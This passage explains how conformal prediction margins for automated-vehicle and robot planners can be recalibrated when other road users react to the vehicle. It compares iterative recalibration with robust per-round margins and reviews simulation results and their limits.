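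False alarms add up over the repeated checks in a drive. In a separate test with Trajectron++ and recorded nuScenes pedestrians, the target false-alarm rate was again about 4% per check, but 13.9% of normal trajectories triggered at least one alarm. The detector identified 91.7% of the trajectories in which a pedestrian's path had been altered to run at the vehicle. The vehicle followed its recorded route, so the test measured only detection, not avoidance.

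Once the planner has switched, safety depends entirely on the fallback. The speed limit must be correct, the car must follow its motion model, and a plan that avoids the whole reachable set must exist at the moment of the switch. A car travelling at 10 metres per second that can brake at 5 m/s² needs two seconds and 10 metres to stop. In that time, a pedestrian running towards it covers 9 metres. Contreras and colleagues require a distance of 2 metres between them, so braking alone is too late if the pedestrian starts less than 21 metres ahead. Two missed checks take about 0.4 seconds and add another 6 metres to the distance needed.

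The pedestrian can still reach the car after it stops. The simulated car could also reverse, which a real car may be unable to do with traffic behind it. The requirements are even harder to meet around human drivers, because a human-driven car's worst-case reachable set soon covers every lane, like the 36-metre disc in the earlier example. On a busy motorway, the fallback might therefore have no safe plan when the alarm goes off.

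## Drivers who react to the automated vehicle

Suppose engineers record how drivers in the main lane respond to an automated vehicle that merges briskly, with no margin for prediction errors. For 90% of the drivers, the error in the predicted arrival time is below 1.0 seconds, so the engineers add 1.0 seconds to the required headway. The vehicle now hesitates on the ramp. Some drivers close the gap before it can move in and others brake to let it go first, which makes arrival times harder to predict. Covering 90% of arrivals now takes intervals of ±1.5 seconds. If the errors follow a bell curve, the original ±1.0 seconds covers only about 73%.

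The engineers could recalibrate and use 1.5 seconds, but that would make the vehicle hesitate even more, and the drivers would respond to that too. Each set of recordings shows how people drove around the previous planner. Lindemann and colleagues avoided this problem in their 2023 planner by assuming that others don't react to the vehicle. Robust prediction sets require a limit, set in advance, on how much drivers' behavior can shift, but the size of that shift depends on the margin that the engineers are trying to calculate.

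A more cautious automated vehicle can also make human drivers easier to predict. If the vehicle stays well back, they may hold their speed. Prediction sets calibrated on the earlier recordings are then too large. Recalibrating shrinks them, so the vehicle drives less cautiously, which may provoke the drivers' reactions again.

### Recalibrating until nothing changes

Binny and Dixit handle interaction-driven shift, which they call endogenous distribution shift, by repeating the calibration:

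1. Run the planner with the current margins, which start at zero, and record a set of interactions.
2. For each number of steps ahead, take the largest prediction error in each recording as its score, and find the threshold with the usual rank rule.
3. Move the margins most of the way to the new thresholds.
4. Repeat until the margins hardly change.

Whether this process settles depends on two sensitivities. $L_{\mathrm{MPC}}$ limits how much the distribution of trajectories changes for each metre of extra margin. $L_{\mathrm{CP}}$ limits how much the conformal threshold changes for each unit of change in that distribution. If

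$$L_{\mathrm{MPC}}\cdot L_{\mathrm{CP}}<1,$$

one round of driving and recalibrating is a *contraction*, which means that it brings any two starting points closer together. By Banach's fixed-point theorem, the rounds then converge to a single distribution that no longer changes.

In the merge, suppose a margin of $q$ seconds leads to a new threshold of $1+0.5q$. Starting from a margin of zero, the next margins are 1, 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875 seconds, and they approach 2. If drivers react more strongly and the new threshold is $1+1.2q$, the margins are 1, 2.2, 3.6 and 5.4 seconds and grow without limit, so the vehicle would soon stop merging.

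The margin has a fixed point at 2 seconds, where calibrating on recordings made with that margin gives 2 seconds again. The recorded drivers are therefore reacting to the same planner that later drivers will encounter, so the ordinary coverage guarantee applies. It doesn't apply in earlier rounds, because calibration still changes the margin.

The engineer has to stop after a finite number of rounds, and a small change in the margin is only weak evidence that the fixed point is near. After a last change of 0.1 seconds, the margin is still 0.1 seconds from the fixed point if the slope is 0.5, but 1.9 seconds from it if the slope is 0.95.

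Moving the margins only part of the way to the new threshold in step 3 reduces oscillation. Suppose caution makes drivers more predictable and the new threshold is $5-1.5q$. From a margin of 1.8 seconds, full updates give 2.3, 1.55 and 2.68, which get further from the fixed point at 2. Going only halfway each time gives 2.05 and then 1.99. This smoothing can't help when the slope is above 1, because full updates then move the margin away from the fixed point and partial updates move it in the same direction.

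The argument for the contraction condition has a gap. Binny and Dixit measure the change in distribution by the average distance that trajectories move (the 1-Wasserstein distance), and argue that $L_{\mathrm{CP}}$ is at most 1 under mild assumptions. This bound holds for the largest distance that any trajectory moves, but it can fail for the average. Suppose 91% of errors are 0.5 metres and 9% are 3 metres, so the 90% threshold is 0.5 metres. If 2% of drivers switch from the small error to the large one, the average change is 0.05 metres, but the threshold rises by 2.5 metres, which is 50 times as much. The theorem should still work with the largest distance in place of the average, but the condition on the planner's sensitivity must then hold under this stricter measure too.

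### Two and three simulated vehicles

Binny and Dixit tested the method in simulation, with vehicles crossing a circular area to reach goals mostly on the opposite side. Every vehicle used MPC and an LSTM to avoid the others. Only one vehicle added conformal margins in the two-vehicle runs, while all three did in the three-vehicle runs. A run counted as a success if the vehicle reached its goal within 30 seconds without a collision.

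The comparison method calibrated once, on 1,000 trajectories. The methods that calibrated repeatedly used 250 trajectories in each of four rounds, and one version also retrained the predictor each round. The allowed miss rate was 15% with two vehicles and 10% with three.

| Vehicles | Method | Miss rate | Collisions | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | No margins | – | 43.0% | 57.0% |
| 2 | One calibration | 0.3% | 0.0% | 90.5% |
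| 2 | Repeated | 12.4% | 0.5% | 96.5% |
| 2 | Repeated, with retraining | 4.1% | 1.5% | 97.0% |
| 3 | No margins | – | 35.2% | 24.5% |
| 3 | One calibration | 40.4% | 2.3% | 88.5% |
| 3 | Repeated | 11.0% | 1.0% | 87.5% |
| 3 | Repeated, with retraining | 7.1% | 0.0% | 97.0% |

With two vehicles, the single calibration produced sets that were far too large, and in 9.5% of runs the automated vehicle avoided a collision but didn't reach its goal in time. With three vehicles, the sets missed four times as often as allowed. An engineer can't correct for other drivers' reactions just by making every set larger, because the sets may already be too large.

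The abstract reports an improvement in success rate of up to 9.6%, which is the relative increase from 88.5% to 97.0% with three vehicles. This gain of 8.5 percentage points required retraining the predictor. Recalibrating repeatedly without retraining gave a slightly lower success rate than calibrating once, and its miss rate was slightly above the target. With two vehicles, however, recalibration without retraining gave most of the improvement and roughly halved the automated vehicle's deviation from its reference path.

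Collisions can become more frequent before the margins settle. With two vehicles and no retraining, the first margins were large, and there were no collisions. The next calibration used recordings of this cautious driving, in which the other vehicle was easy to predict. The margins shrank, and 6.5% of the following runs ended in a collision. By the fourth round the rate had fallen to 0.5%.

With three vehicles and retraining, the prediction sets in the first round missed 71% of positions overall and 94% of positions one second ahead. The vehicles had not reacted to one another in the initial recordings, so the first sets were based on nearly undisturbed paths. In later rounds, the miss rate fell to 27%, then 12%, and finally 7%.

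In the test with three vehicles, the version without retraining met the stopping rule after four rounds, but its margins began to change again when Binny and Dixit kept running it. They conclude that the fixed point is unstable. A contraction always has a stable fixed point, so the theorem's condition did not hold in this test, unless the changes came from having only 250 trajectories per round. The margins oscillated more with less smoothing, as in the example where caution made drivers more predictable.

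Once an engineer stops changing the margins, the planner is fixed, and the engineer can measure its coverage directly on fresh runs, without relying on the theorem. The miss rates in the table were measured this way. They don't depend on the contraction condition, but they apply only to the simulated vehicles in the test.

### Adding a margin before the policy changes

In *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025) aim for coverage in every round of policy updates. Before deploying a new policy, they calculate how far the change could move other road users and enlarge the prediction set by that distance.

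Their model describes the vehicle's position $x_t$ and the pedestrian's position $y_t$ by

$$x_{t+1}=f_X(x_t,u_t),\qquad y_{t+1}=f_Y(y_t,x_t,u_t,\nu_t),$$

where $u_t$ is the vehicle's control and $\nu_t$ is a random term for the pedestrian's intentions. The policy π is a fixed list of controls for the whole drive, so this is open-loop planning.

Both functions must be Lipschitz continuous. For example, if the vehicle's position changes by one metre, the pedestrian's next position may change by at most $L_{Yx}$ metres. The constants $L_{Yy}$ and $L_{Yu}$ limit the effects of the pedestrian's own position and the vehicle's control, and $L_{Xx}$ and $L_{Xu}$ do the same for the vehicle's motion. From these constants, Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues prove a lemma about the same pedestrian, with the same intentions, facing two different policies:

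$$\max_{t}\|y_t(\pi')-y_t(\pi)\|\;\le\;\beta_T\,\max_t\|u_t'-u_t\|,$$

$$A_T=L_{Xu}\left(1+L_{Xx}+\dots+L_{Xx}^{T-1}\right),\qquad \beta_T=\left(1+L_{Yy}+\dots+L_{Yy}^{T-1}\right)\left(L_{Yu}+A_T\,L_{Yx}\right).$$

The proof traces how changing a control affects the rest of the drive. The change first moves the vehicle, by at most $A_T$ times the size of the change. The vehicle's new position then affects the pedestrian at every step, and the pedestrian's earlier displacement carries over into later steps.

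The nonconformity score is the largest distance between the predicted and actual positions during the drive. If a policy change moves the pedestrian by at most $M$ metres, it raises the score by at most $M$. So if a threshold $q$ covers 90% of pedestrians under the old policy, $q+M$ covers at least 90% under the new one. This is *adversarially robust conformal prediction*, which raises a threshold by the most an adversary could add to the score, with the planner's policy change in place of the adversary.

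The next radius $r_{j+1}$ must therefore satisfy

$$r_{j+1}\;\ge\;q_j+\beta_T\,\|\pi_{j+1}-\pi_j\|_\infty,$$

where $q_j$ is the threshold from the current round and the last factor is the largest change in the controls. The new policy depends on the new radius, so $r_{j+1}$ affects both sides. The planner can search for the smallest radius that works, which means solving the planning problem many times. There is also a direct formula if the controls change by at most $L_U$ for each metre of radius. With $\kappa=\beta_T L_U<1$, the smallest radius is

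$$r_{j+1}=\begin{cases}\dfrac{q_j+\kappa r_j}{1+\kappa} & \text{if } q_j\le r_j,\\[2ex]\dfrac{q_j-\kappa r_j}{1-\kappa} & \text{if } q_j>r_j.\end{cases}$$

Suppose the current radius is 2 metres, the measured threshold is 0.8 metres and κ is 0.25. The next radius is 1.04 metres, because reducing the radius by 0.96 metres could move the pedestrian by up to 0.24 metres, which is added to the threshold. If the threshold stays at 0.8 metres in the next round, the radius falls to 0.85 metres.

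While the radius is shrinking, a large κ mainly slows progress. With κ at 9, which is outside the lemma, the same formula would give a radius of 1.88 metres, which still satisfies the inequality. But if the measured threshold is larger than the current radius and κ is 1 or more, the inequality has no solution, because every increase in the radius requires at least as much additional margin.

### What the guarantee for each round requires

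The method must start with a safe radius $r_0$. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues suggest choosing one large enough to be safe under any policy the vehicle might use. This may be possible near a pedestrian, who covers only a few metres in a few seconds. For cars on a motorway, such a radius may approach the 36 metres of the worst-case disc from the reachability section. The planner would then have no first plan to improve on.

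The planning problem must also have a solution in every round. Because the plan is open-loop, the vehicle can't respond if a driver accelerates halfway through a merge.

Each round's guarantee has a confidence level, set to 95% in the tests. If each round had a 5% chance of a bad calibration set, the probability that all 20 sets were good could be as low as zero. The actual risk is much smaller because the method uses Vovk's simple recipe, which takes the 939th smallest of 1,000 scores for a 90% target. The chance that this score covers less than 90% of cases is below one in 10,000.

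The proof that the radius converges requires κ below 1/3, whereas plain recalibration requires only a product below 1. The two conditions concern nearly the same quantity, because κ also limits how much the threshold changes for each metre of radius. The proof needs the stricter condition because the extra margin can make the radius overshoot when it has to grow. The bound on the final error is also weak when κ is close to 1/3. With κ at 0.3, calibration errors of up to 5 centimetres could leave the radius half a metre from the fixed point.

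### A simulated pedestrian and simulated quadcopters

In the main test, a car had five seconds to pass a pedestrian and had to stay at least 0.8 metres away. The case study gives no units, but metres and seconds fit the numbers. The pedestrian walked at 0.5 metres per second and also moved away from the car. This added movement was 0.5 metres per second when the car was 1 metre away, and faster when it was closer. By design, the predictor did not account for this reaction. Each round had 1,000 runs, with a 90% target.

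Both versions of the method kept coverage at the target while the radius shrank from its large initial value to about 0.78 metres. The route also scored better on the planner's objective. When Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues recalibrated in each round without the extra margin, coverage fell almost to zero in the early rounds and recovered later. The cause is probably the same as in the two-vehicle simulation. A car that keeps far away hardly disturbs the pedestrian, so the measured errors are small and the radius shrinks. The next plan then passes close by, and the pedestrian moves further than the new radius allows.

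Calibrating only once gave a radius of about 0.54 metres, and coverage again fell almost to zero. Coverage fell so far in these cases partly because the simulated pedestrians were nearly identical. The random part of their movement has a standard deviation of only 0.11 metres after five seconds, so a radius that is slightly too small misses nearly all of them. Real pedestrians vary more, so coverage would fall less abruptly.

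The same simulation shows how loose the formula for $\beta_T$ can be. If the car and pedestrian stay at least 0.8 metres apart, the formula gives about 190, which would allow a 0.1 metre-per-second change in the car's speed to move the pedestrian by 19 metres. The two paths could actually separate by at most 10 metres, even with opposite reactions throughout the five seconds, because the car never pushes the pedestrian faster than 1 metre per second. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues acknowledge that the bound grows exponentially with the length of the drive and can be too conservative. They suggest estimating the sensitivities instead, by running the planner with several radii and taking the steepest change between any two. This estimate can be wrong, which lowers the overall confidence.

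A second test used six simulated quadcopters, one of which ran the method with κ at 0.6. The radius fell from 8 metres to about 1 metre in five rounds. This κ is above the limit of 1/3, but that limit matters only when the radius has to grow, and any κ below 1 is enough while it shrinks.

All the methods avoided collisions in every quadcopter run, even the methods without the extra margin. The other quadcopters had trained together to avoid one another, so a policy change affected them little. The test therefore shows that the method can reduce an overly cautious radius, but not that the extra margin prevents accidents. The radius was the largest of five separate thresholds, one for each of the other quadcopters, so the 90% guarantee doesn't cover all five together, just as it doesn't cover all three drivers together in the merge.

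### Is safety before convergence worth the assumptions?

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues object to methods that guarantee safety only after convergence, because convergence is generally not guaranteed. They are criticizing an iterative method for robots in crowds by Huang, Ji and colleagues, but the objection applies equally to Binny and Dixit's method, which they don't mention. In its early rounds, Binny and Dixit's method had a miss rate of 71% in one test and a collision rate of 6.5% in another.

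The objection matters most if the rounds take place on public roads. In a simulator, 6.5% of runs can end in a collision without hurting anyone, and only the final planner has to be safe. But that planner is at a fixed point only for simulated drivers. If real drivers close gaps more readily than simulated ones, the margins will start to change again on the road, and the first rounds there have no guarantee.

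Covering each round removes this risk but requires the engineer to know more. Binny and Dixit's method requires the product of sensitivities to be below 1, but their algorithm never uses its value, and the engineer can watch whether the margins settle. The method of Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues requires a numerical value for κ or $\beta_T$. If that value is too low, the added margin is too small and the guarantee fails, possibly without any sign until people react more strongly than expected. Their method is still the better starting point for public roads, because it begins with a large radius and reduces it gradually, while plain recalibration begins with no margin.

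Both approaches need a lot of driving. A test vehicle that records 50 merges a day would need 20 days to collect the 1,000 cases for one round. Twenty rounds would take more than a year, and the traffic would have to stay the same apart from its response to the vehicle.

### Controllers that respond during the drive

A car in a real merge continually adjusts to what it observes. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates*, extend the method to such feedback controllers. CBF stands for control barrier function, and CLF for control Lyapunov function, which a controller uses to bring a system towards a target state. However, the conformal threshold now limits a different source of uncertainty, the error in the controlled system's own motion model, and no other road user reacts.

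The problem is similarly circular because a larger error margin makes the controller steer differently, which takes the system into states where its model may be more or less accurate. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues give an artificial example in which calibration makes a safe system unsafe. The model has the wrong sign for the control's effect, so a command meant to increase the position $x$ reduces it. The safe set is $x \ge 0$.

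During calibration, the controller always gives a small negative command. This actually increases $x$, so every run is safe. Calibration then measures a large model error, so the barrier function gives a strong positive command, which its model predicts will move the system further into the safe set, but the real system moves the opposite way. With the example's numbers, every run becomes unsafe and exceeds the calibrated limit on model error. The calibration data did not reveal this problem because they contained no positive commands.

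The proposed update uses the same formula for the next margin, with κ based on how much the controller's response to each state can change. In a simulated maze with 17 obstacles and a 90% coverage target, the update reached 99.8%. Recalibrating without the extra margin reached 87.2%, and calibrating once reached 66.8%. The update's coverage was so high largely because the simple recipe takes the 198th smallest of only 200 scores. All three methods avoided every obstacle. In a test with an inverted pendulum, calibrating once worked well.

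For a merge, an engineer would have to combine this feedback with the other drivers' reactions. The vehicle's response to a driver would then change what the driver does next, and κ would have to account for the whole exchange.

### Measuring how strongly drivers react

The lemma compares the same person, with the same intentions, under two policies. In a simulator, an engineer can do this by running both policies with the same random numbers. A human driver meets the vehicle once, under one policy, so nobody can observe what that driver would have done under the other.

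Human reactions may also not be Lipschitz continuous. Suppose a driver yields if the merging vehicle will be at least half a second ahead at the merge point, and otherwise accelerates past it. Changing the vehicle's arrival time by a hundredth of a second could then change the driver's position by ten metres, so no useful $\beta_T$ exists for this driver.

The distribution over many drivers can still change smoothly if they have different thresholds for switching between yielding and accelerating. For example, a small policy change might make 2% of drivers switch, while the others move by at most 0.3 metres. Calibrating for 92% coverage and adding 0.3 metres would then keep 90% coverage under the new policy. This is the Lévy–Prokhorov correction from the section on changed traffic. It seems to suit human drivers better than a limit on how much each driver's behaviour can change, but the engineer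 still has to know both the 2% and the 0.3 metres.

An experiment could measure the overall reaction without comparing individuals. At the same ramp, the vehicle would choose at random between two margins, and the engineer would compare the resulting error thresholds. If the errors follow a bell curve with a 90% threshold of about 1.2 seconds, 1,000 merges at each margin would give a 95% confidence interval of about ±0.09 seconds for the difference between the thresholds. With margins 0.2 seconds apart, the interval for the slope would be ±0.47. A measured slope of 0.5 would then be compatible with anything from almost no reaction to a reaction so strong that the margins barely converge.

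Margins that differ by a full second would reduce the uncertainty to ±0.09, but they would give only the average slope between the two margins, and drivers might react much more strongly somewhere in between. The larger margin would also need some other guarantee of safety during the experiment.

Selim, Cipriani and Johansson (2026), in *Beyond Policy Support*, estimate interaction-driven shift from existing nuPlan recordings. For a candidate path, they ask how well the recorded movements of the surrounding traffic fit with it:

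$$\Delta_I=\log\frac{p(\text{traffic}\mid\text{recorded path})}{p(\text{traffic}\mid\text{candidate path})}.$$

In the earlier replay example, the planner brakes while the car behind continues at full speed. The planner's path looks normal by itself because braking is common in the data, but this combination is rare, so $\Delta_I$ is large.

Two classifiers are used to estimate $\Delta_I$. The first learns to distinguish recorded combinations of path and traffic from combinations with a candidate path. The second sees only the vehicle's path. Subtracting the second classifier's score from the first's removes the effect of an unusual path and leaves the part due to interaction. The planner learns from the recordings by reinforcement learning, with a penalty for candidate paths whose $\Delta_I$ is too large. On a set of difficult nuPlan scenarios with reactive simulated traffic, the penalty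 raised the driving score from 70.1 to 72.9 out of 100.

The measure proposed by Selim and colleagues could help to bound a loss of coverage, although they don't construct prediction sets. The average of $\Delta_I$ over the recorded traffic is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two distributions of traffic. By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance between these distributions is at most the square root of half this divergence. If the average were 0.02, coverage would therefore fall by at most 10 percentage points.

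However, the recordings show only which movements occur together, not which ones cause the others. A human driver may have slowed down because a neighbour was already cutting in. Slowing down would then be correlated with being cut off in the data, even if it does not cause other drivers to cut in. Choosing margins at random, as in the ramp experiment, avoids this problem.

None of the three conformal papers tested its method with human drivers. Their vehicles, pedestrians and quadcopters were simulated, and the maze and pendulum experiments had no other road users. Selim and colleagues did test their planner on a snow-covered track, where a full-size autonomous truck followed other vehicles and handled overtaking. They present these trials as qualitative evidence that the planner works with real sensors and a real truck, not as evidence of how strongly other drivers react to the truck.
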